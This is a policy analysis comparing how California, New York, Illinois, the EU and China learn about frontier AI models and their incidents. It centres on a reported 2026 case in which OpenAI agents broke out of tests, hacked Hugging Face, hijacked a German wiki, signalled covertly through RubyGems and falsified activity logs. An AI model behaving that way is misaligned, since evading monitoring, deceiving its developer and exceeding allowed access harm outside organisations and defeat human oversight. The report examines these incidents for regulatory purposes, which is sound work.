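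The incident does not meet the legal definition of loss of control for the same reason. Most people would say that OpenAI had lost control of models that were breaking into another company, but this did not injure anyone.

Deception is the difficult case because it requires no injury. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deceiving the developer to evade its monitoring. There are two other conditions, and whether either was met is open to argument.

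The act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED concluded that this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. The text can be read more narrowly, because "this behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI says it designed the test to measure hacking skill. The exclusion plainly covers a test designed to see whether a model will falsify its logs. But if a model falsifies its logs during a test of something else, the developer has learned something it was not looking for, which is a good reason for a report.

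The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the act does not say how to measure an increase. One could argue that models able to find an unknown software flaw, move through a company's network and hide their tracks have made a billion-dollar cyberattack more likely. One could also argue that a break-in to find the answers to a test, with limited damage, does not show this. The developer judges this first, because it must decide whether to file.

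Cal OES therefore has a strong case on the three kinds of incident that require harm, but a weaker one on deception. A cautious company could have reported under the deception clause, and the state could have argued that the clause required a report.

A report might not have told the state much sooner, because the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI announced the attack in July, within about two weeks of its start. The date of discovery is harder to establish. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If that activity had been reportable, Cal OES would have had a warning before the attack, but the act as written gave the company no clear duty to report it. Mission Local also found that SB 53 did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, which became public later, or an incident in May in which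 OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, eventually sued OpenAI over the attack under other laws. The suit, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. He also complained that the company had not provided detailed information on dozens of the others (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain internal records that SB 53 never required OpenAI to file.

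### The argument over the narrow text

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, changed his emphasis over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong and that he had worked hard with the Governor on a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". By September, while running for Congress, he was telling Mission Local that critics who had called his earlier warnings science fiction were wrong. He believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act.

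SB 1047 would have gone well beyond reporting by requiring safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down, and yearly outside audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the state could have begun setting up those audits and required companies to take steps against loss of control. It is impossible to know whether that would have prevented the attack. The state would probably have learned more about OpenAI's testing arrangements, because an auditor would have been there to examine them. Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047, by covering only the largest models, could give the public "a false sense of security". The same criticism applies to SB 53's threshold.

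The state has defended the narrow definition. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Newsom's office said the law was designed to be updated as threats change. In a statement when he signed it, Newsom said the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry grow (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

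Two better arguments support keeping the text narrow. The first is that unimportant reports can swamp a small office, but this is not very persuasive when so few companies are covered. If all 80 of the incidents that Bonta mentioned had been reportable and had happened in a single year, Cal OES would have received about three reports every two weeks. The stronger argument is that harm is easy to establish. People can generally agree on whether someone was injured, while the dispute over "materially increased catastrophic risk" shows how much room a test based on risk leaves for disagreement. A company facing a fine of up to $1 million deserves to know what it has to report.

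But under a test based on harm, the state learns of a danger only after the damage has occurred. That fits badly with the act's findings, in which the Legislature says that incident reports will let the government respond when models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". A clear rule need not depend on injury. For example, the law could require a report whenever a model gets into a computer system that its developer has no right to enter. Officials could check that as easily as an injury, and the rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

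OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, has proposed something similar. In August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or under evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor. Unless the Legislature also required developers to report what they find, Cal OES would know no more than before.

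*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence for later laws. On this view, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, provided that it can verify what they say. According to the report, California still has to ensure, among other things, that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The attack on Hugging Face was the clearest case so far of a frontier model attacking an outside company, and SB 53 produced no evidence about it. The public and the state learned what they know about the attack from OpenAI, Hugging Face and investigators whom OpenAI admitted on its own terms.

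The other gap in SB 53 is verification. Two months after Newsom signed the law, Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The paper quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". In 2026 he signed two laws on state oversight of independent AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405 (Mondaq, *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps*, 2026), but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an independent auditor.

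### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes into force on 1 January 2027. Its author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, built on SB 53, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The most important difference may be that large developers must register with the state, from November 2026, and disclose who owns them.

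California has no register of covered companies. Each company decides for itself whether it passes the thresholds, and sends nothing if it concludes that it does not. Cal OES therefore has no list to check filings against, which is part of the reason Bauer-Kahan could not tell whether companies were complying. In New York, officials will at least know which companies accept that they are covered, and can ask why one of them has not filed. A company that wrongly decides it is exempt would still be missing from New York's register, but its absence would be easier to notice.

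Knowing who owns a company helps officials identify who could direct the use of its most capable models, which is relevant to the fear that a few people might use one for their own ends. It can also reveal foreign investors who may be interested in the technology. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report anything about their owners, though they must count their affiliates' revenue.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which keeps the register, supervises banks and insurers and is used to examining private companies and handling their confidential data. Cal OES is an emergency agency that usually deals with disasters. It may therefore read the reports mainly to see whether something requires a response, while a financial regulator is more likely to use them to follow a company over years. Neither agency's background provides expertise in AI, so both will have to hire people who have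 it.

New York also gives developers less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours after determining that it has happened, compared with 15 days in California. If an attack is still under way, the twelve-day difference could affect whether officials can warn other potential victims.

The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the act's definition of an incident. If New York's office reads that definition the way Cal OES read California's, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would go unreported there too. The act was not yet in force when the summer's incidents became known, so no one has tested its definition against a real case.

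### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois passed SB 315, written by Representative Daniel Didech, in 2026. KTVU describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. California had considered this requirement twice, in SB 1047 and in early versions of SB 53, and dropped it both times. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the state receives the company's own account of its safety work, whereas Illinois requires an outsider to examine that work, which could reveal problems the company overlooked or preferred not to mention. The value of the audits will depend on how good the auditors are, who pays them and how much of their findings the state sees.

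Ziosi counts both the New York and Illinois laws among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. As a result, all three states will hold information about much the same companies, but they may not share it. SB 53 lets Cal OES forward incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. A developer could therefore report an incident in New York on 4 March, and Californian officials might hear of it only on 16 March, or never, if the company judged that it did not qualify in California.

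Wiener, Bores and Didech, who wrote the laws, evidently do not think they are enough. On 4 September 2026 they jointly called on the leading companies to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development, with independent verification. KTVU reports that they said this was no replacement for government action, but that the technology was likely to move faster than governments could.

| Law | Dates | Main duties | Outside safety audits |
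|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (Wiener) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Published framework and transparency reports. Incident reports to Cal OES within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Summaries of internal-use risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. No register or ownership disclosure. | Not required |
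| New York, RAISE Act (Bores) | Passed in 2025; registration from November 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Registration and ownership disclosure with an office in the Department of Financial Services. Incident reports within 72 hours. | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 (Didech) | Passed in 2026 | A framework on the model of SB 53, with independent checks on safety. | Required |

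## What the EU AI Act makes developers tell the Commission

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires frontier developers to report more to the European Commission than any American state requires, and sometimes to report it earlier. A developer must notify the Commission of a model that crosses a compute threshold, and the notice can be due before training ends. The Act also applies to American companies that offer models in Europe. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that a US address "does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach". But most of the duties concern models that a company places on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about what a company must report on a model it keeps for itself.

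### The threshold and the two-week deadline

The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts.

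The threshold is a tenth of California's. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros at the time, and the Commission can update the threshold.

The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52* page). The two weeks can therefore start while training is still only planned. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, developers plan their computing in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

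The Act does not specify when a developer planning a training run counts as knowing that it will reach 10²⁵ FLOP. It could be when the company approves the budget, when it reserves the chips, or when the run starts. A developer that wanted to wait could argue that plans change and that nobody knows a run will reach the threshold until it does. For a very large run, this would gain little time. A model trained on a cluster of Astra's size could cross the threshold on the second day, which would make the notice due by about day 16, while a run that takes months would still be going on.

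Officials may not learn much from the notice. Article 52 requires information showing that the model meets the threshold, which need not include where the developer trains the model or how it protects the weights. The developer can also argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a developer fails to notify it, the Commission can still designate the model, but only if it learns of the model some other way.

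### Documents, frameworks and model reports

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, advises providers to have these complete and consistent before they are requested by the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who holds copies of the documents and deals with the AI Office.

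Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act gives few details of how to do this. Independent experts appointed by the Commission supplied them in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is the most relevant here.

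Under the Code, a company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages the risks of the models it develops, sells and uses. The framework sorts risks into tiers and sets out the protections each tier needs. The company must also give the AI Office an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must justify it.

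The company must approve the framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

A Model Report covers a single model. The company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and gives the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The samples let officials compare a score with what the model did, which they cannot do with the summaries that California receives. The report also covers the safety measures and their limitations, how the company protects the weights, and what access outside evaluators had. The company must include the evaluators' own reports where confidentiality allows.

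In the Model Report, the company outlines the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ from the current ones. It must also report changes that affect risk more widely. Samwald and colleagues give as examples a new scaling law (a relationship between the resources used to develop a model and its performance), a much more efficient architecture, and written reasoning that people find harder to follow.

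The company doesn't have to send the AI Office any of this until the model goes on the market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if it has already sent an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must update the reports on the most capable models it has on the market at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month.

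Suppose a company new to models of this size commits on 1 March 2027 to a training run far above 10²⁵ FLOP and releases the model on 1 September. If the notice period starts with that commitment, the company must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that day, it must approve its framework by 12 April and give it to the AI Office by 19 April. The Model Report is due on 1 September, or 22 September with the longest allowed delay. The Commission would know for months that the model was coming, but it might not see the test results until release day or three weeks later. The company's staff could have been using the model all summer. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the company to wait for the Commission's approval before release.

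Some of the most detailed material stays with the company until the AI Office requests it. This includes a description of the model's architecture and of how other software uses the model. Companies must keep these records for at least ten years after release.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

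Companies that did not sign the Code of Practice have the same duties under the Act if they place such models on the EU market, but they have to show compliance by other adequate means. OpenAI agreed to provide a Model Report on the day of release, so the AI Office can hold it to that. To require the same of Meta, which did not sign, officials would have to argue from the general wording of the Act.

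Signing also benefits the company. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether companies that sign follow the Code, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But according to the chapter itself, following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act.

### Reports of serious incidents

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". For signatories, the Code replaces this phrase with deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

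| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of weights by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

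A company must also report an event if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused it. The deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death. An attack can still be spreading when the report arrives, and a warning may help other targets. Companies must report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's law requires a report only if someone is killed or injured.

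The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company adds to it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then has 60 days to send a final report with a root cause analysis. California requires much less detail in its "short and plain statement."

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their hacking incidents before the public knew (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed an incident report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. The agents were active there from 11 May to 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

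Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when OpenAI had filed that report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* focuses on the date, because a report filed in September about events in May would be hard to reconcile with the duty to report "without undue delay". Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether that duty led to a timely report.

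OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, in which its agents reportedly used RubyGems, a platform for software developers, to communicate before the attack on Hugging Face. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed one, and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. As in California, the company first decides whether to report, and officials can question that decision only if they hear about the incident some other way.

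### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Before then, it needed a developer's consent to examine a model. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still withholding Claude Mythos. The Next Web says the EU sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June.

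Under Article 91, the Commission can now require a provider to hand over documents and any further information needed to show that it complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so after a warning from the Scientific Panel, and can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that officials can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

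The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Righini points out that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is an offence even if the model turns out to be safe.

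Using these powers takes staff and equipment. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and they have to supervise every company that offers such models in Europe. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions the addition of a Scientific Panel of 60 experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. Until these environments are ready, its evaluations will probably rely heavily on access that developers set up.

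### The requests of August 2026 and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which looks too late, since *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

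The Commission sent two sets of requests. One, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had published no adequate summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. The other, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Some other developers received no security questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission has not named the recipients.

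The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company need not answer a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a false answer. According to Mondaq, Article 91 requests to providers of general-purpose models are legally binding, and ignoring one can lead to a fine.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the security questions covered the protection of models, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the questions is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This question is directly relevant to the summer's incidents, which began inside test environments.

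By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 says all the replies concerned safety and security, but this probably merges the two sets. Three days later, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, and that the Commission was investigating both over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Constantin relayed the report but could not confirm it. The Commission does not appear to have announced a breach or a fine by early December.

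### A model trained in the United States and used only inside the company

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas with 10²⁷ FLOP and uses it only for its own research. Its duties under the Act depend on whether it has placed the model on the EU market, not on where it trained the model. The Act can be read in several ways on whether this company has done so.

The narrowest reading follows the Act's definitions, which Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure* sets out. A provider is someone who places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it markets them. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release. On this reading, the company in Texas doesn't have to tell the Commission anything. In *The OpenAI-Hugging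 Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes from Article 2(8) that even the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the reporting rules.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the notification duty, which can fall due while a model is still in training, before anyone could have placed it on the market. The two fit together if the duty applies to a company that intends to release its model, but then what the Commission learns depends on the company's intentions. While OpenAI still planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have had to notify the Commission of the model if it was above the threshold. After the cancellation, it would no longer have had to deliver a Model Report. A company that had never planned a release might not have to notify the Commission at all.

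Digital SME, an association of small technology companies, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released in Europe. The Code supports this view. Its definition of a model includes the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards, so a company could not escape its duties by running a less restricted version of a public model internally. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The obvious example would be an incident involving a model unrelated to any released one.

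On a broader reading, the rules cover a model's whole life. Virkkunen has said so, according to Arab48, and signatories of the Code accept that they should manage risks during development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, and the quoted phrase seems to assume that the model eventually reaches the market. A company could accept the Code in full and still say that it did not apply to a model the company would never put on the market.

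Some internal use arguably also counts as placing a model on the market. A recital excludes a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that a model essential to a service offered to the public may be covered even if customers never use it directly. There is a good case that a hidden model that screens every message to a public chatbot is essential. The case is weaker for a model that supervises training, as OpenAI's did for Astra, and weaker still for one that only helps researchers write code. The recital does not define "essential", and recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties.

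The narrow reading fits the text best for the model in Texas, and would also fit best if the company sold the model in the United States but not in Europe. The Commission's best way to learn about such a model is through the company's released models. A signatory's framework must take into account the models the company is developing and using, and its Model Reports must describe the company's plans for the next six months, so officials may learn in general terms that a more capable model exists.

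The readings also differ on which incidents companies must report. On the narrow reading, OpenAI had nothing to report to the Commission when its internal research model reached a public chatbot in September 2026. If the Act covers a model's whole life, the company would have had to decide whether this was a serious cybersecurity breach and, if it was, report it within five days. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic could bring the dispute to the EU's courts, because a company that believes its test environment lies outside the Act could refuse to describe it and challenge any fine.

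## What China's government learns from its own developers

In China a company needs the government's approval before it opens a general-purpose chatbot to the public, and officials test the model first. Neither the EU nor any American state requires this. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, grants the approval, and most of its questions concern what a model might tell its users. The procedure does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

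### Which services must file

The main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. It applies to services that provide generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It does not cover research and development, or business and industrial uses that do not serve the public directly. Among public services, only those able to influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing. That wording is vague, but it would be hard to argue that it excludes a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users.

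A guide for companies from the Guangzhou city government describes three procedures:

- Algorithm filing covers recommendation algorithms as well as generative AI. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider enters its name, the type and purpose of the algorithm, its own safety assessment and a description for the public on a CAC website.
- Large-model filing covers the generative service itself and needs approval from the provincial and then the national office.
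- Registration covers applications that call a model someone has already filed. Local offices handle it and do not ask for a security assessment.

A company with a new chatbot asks its provincial office for a filing form, then assesses the model itself using a method the state prescribes. The 2024 version of that method, available in English as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, requires the company to submit the results with its filing. The filing also describes the training data, how the algorithm works and how content is moderated. The company attaches its privacy policy, its rules for data labelers, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.

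The company must also supply two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation switched on and one with it switched off, so officials can see what the model produces without that moderation.

The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company has to rewrite the documents or adjust the model and apply again. If it passes, the office sends the file to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents and the model again before issuing a filing number. The company writes the security assessment itself, but unlike the summaries that developers send to California, the assessment comes with the means for officials to check part of it.

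### What the tests measure

*Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, supports the filing and testing work. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a developer must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information". The developer must sample again after collection, keep records of where the data came from and hold contracts for any data it bought.

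At least 90 per cent of a sample of the finished model's outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. This threshold applies to the outputs before any filtering.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the 2024 version, notes that regulators elsewhere would recognise some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal data. Other parts, on how to answer questions about China's political system and history, are specific to the country's censored internet. A model could pass the 90 per cent test and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, because the test counts objectionable answers and does not measure skill.

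CSET also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The number of filings supports that doubt, since reviewers with so many to get through probably cannot study any one model for long. According to the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, 133 services completed their filing in September and October, or more than two a day. That brought the total to 1,245, with another 955 applications registered locally. These totals count services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

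The state can at least find out who has not filed. Applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use, and in 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against unfiled models. Officials also used the campaign to check how companies managed their training data, according to Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025*, a law firm's review. In Shanghai, officials had 15 large platforms, including the video site Bilibili, remove unfiled AI products.

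### What never enters the file

The file covers only a model that is ready, or nearly ready, for the public. The Guangzhou guide does not list training compute, where the chips are, how the weights are protected or the company's next model, although the form may cover some of this. The 2024 method did require a security assessment of the supply chain for the model's hardware. Officials may learn from it which chips a service depends on, information that a company using smuggled or diverted chips may want to hide.

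A Chinese company that trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and used it only for its own research would not have to file anything under the Interim Measures. China's rules are similar to the narrow reading of the EU's AI Act in this respect, but they give officials less warning before a model is released publicly, because the CAC's procedure starts only when a company wants to launch.

A laboratory that only publishes a model's weights for download might not need to file. The 2025 standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface "etc.", and a file of weights is neither. A company that ran a public chatbot on those weights would need to file.

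In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments published draft rules on ethics reviews for AI work. Under the draft, outside experts would have to do a second review of research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, systems for steering public opinion, and the merging of humans and machines. Reviewers could then learn of a project before it had a product. But the list is based on the type of project, so it would not necessarily include a large training run for a general-purpose model.

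Peking University's registration form for large-model projects shows what a fuller inventory could look like. The university asks departments whether a project involves pretraining, whether it is still in development or testing, when they expect to release it, and whether only the developers use it. It also asks about the model's architecture and whether the underlying model has a state filing. The form is internal to the university, and there is no public sign that the state collects the same details from companies.

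### Incident reports

Chinese reporting deadlines are much shorter than those in California, New York or the EU. Under CAC rules issued in September 2025, an ordinary network operator must report a cybersecurity incident above the lowest grade to its provincial CAC office within four hours of discovering it.

A guide published the same month by the national cybersecurity standards committee covers generative AI specifically. It sorts incidents into four grades by whom they affect, the losses to the business and the harm to society. Incidents above the lowest grade include large data leaks and serious breaches of "core socialist values". A provider should report such an incident at once if it happens five times in 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or may have a bad effect on society.

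These rules are better suited to leaks and offensive output than to a model that escapes from a test. If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke into another Chinese company, the victim would probably have to report the attack within four hours. It is less clear whether the laboratory would have to report its own loss of control, and an escape that harmed nobody outside the laboratory might not count as an incident.

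The rules on AI services that simulate human interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, have added a little to the public record. The CAC's November notice includes one such service among the new filings. Officials and the public can learn from such filings which companion-style products exist, but little about the laboratories that make them.

### Party, investors and local government

Chinese officials also have less formal ways of learning about a laboratory, some of them publicly documented. Shanghai, for example, chooses computing companies to recommend to local AI developers. To get on the list in 2025, a company had to connect its computing centre to the city's platform for monitoring energy efficiency, according to a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization. The city can see how efficiently the centre uses power, and perhaps when its load rises,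 but not which model is being trained there. The platform also would not detect training on chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia.

Developers also have documented contact with the government through drafting standards. The organisations that wrote the 2025 standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, alongside the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Engineers from the laboratories and the security services had to agree on how to test a model. Officials presumably learned a good deal about the laboratories' working methods, but the document records only who took part.

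City governments also deal with developers directly. Shanghai had registered 211 generative AI services by 3 August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

Most other claims about what the state knows rest on inference. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party branch wherever three or more party members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide for the branch's activities, so a large laboratory almost certainly has one. A branch could pass on news of an unreleased model, but no public evidence shows how often that happens or whether its members would know about a restricted project.

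Funds owned by city governments have invested in several developers, including Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. A shareholder would normally see the accounts and might learn how much a company plans to spend on computing. Outsiders can only guess what the funds tell Beijing.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. A company asked for its records on an unreleased model would find it hard to refuse. But none of the published rules gives officials regular information about training runs or internal use of models. Officials can probably learn almost anything about a laboratory they choose to investigate, but they probably know less about the others than outsiders often assume.

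### What open weights show foreign governments

Foreign governments have no access to CAC files, but many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which American companies rarely do for their best models. A foreign testing institute can download a model, run it on its own machines without telling the developer, and retrain it to remove the safeguards. It can also measure the model's skills, including the hacking skills that the Chinese standard does not test.

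The weights also help with estimates of training compute. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and built R1, which drew worldwide attention early in 2025, on top of it. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), which anyone can check in the published files. DeepSeek reported that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures by six, to count the arithmetic needed to run each token through the model and then adjust the weights, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

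The weights do not show how many tokens the model was trained on, so half of that calculation relies on DeepSeek's own report. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text, the true figure would be twice as high. Nor can the weights be used to confirm its statement that the final run took 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or to find out what it spent on failed experiments or whether it was already running a stronger model internally. If the laboratories stopped publishing weights, foreign governments would lose even this limited information.

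### What the US–China dialogue is meant to exchange

The United States and China have also agreed to share some information directly. Their first attempt, at talks in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). That November, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

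China's Commerce Ministry said Chinese and US officials held a first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a separate channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements. The main difference is that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI".

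Neither announcement promises information about particular laboratories. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave slightly more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An American official could learn from those best practices how the CAC tests a chatbot without learning anything about DeepSeek's next model.

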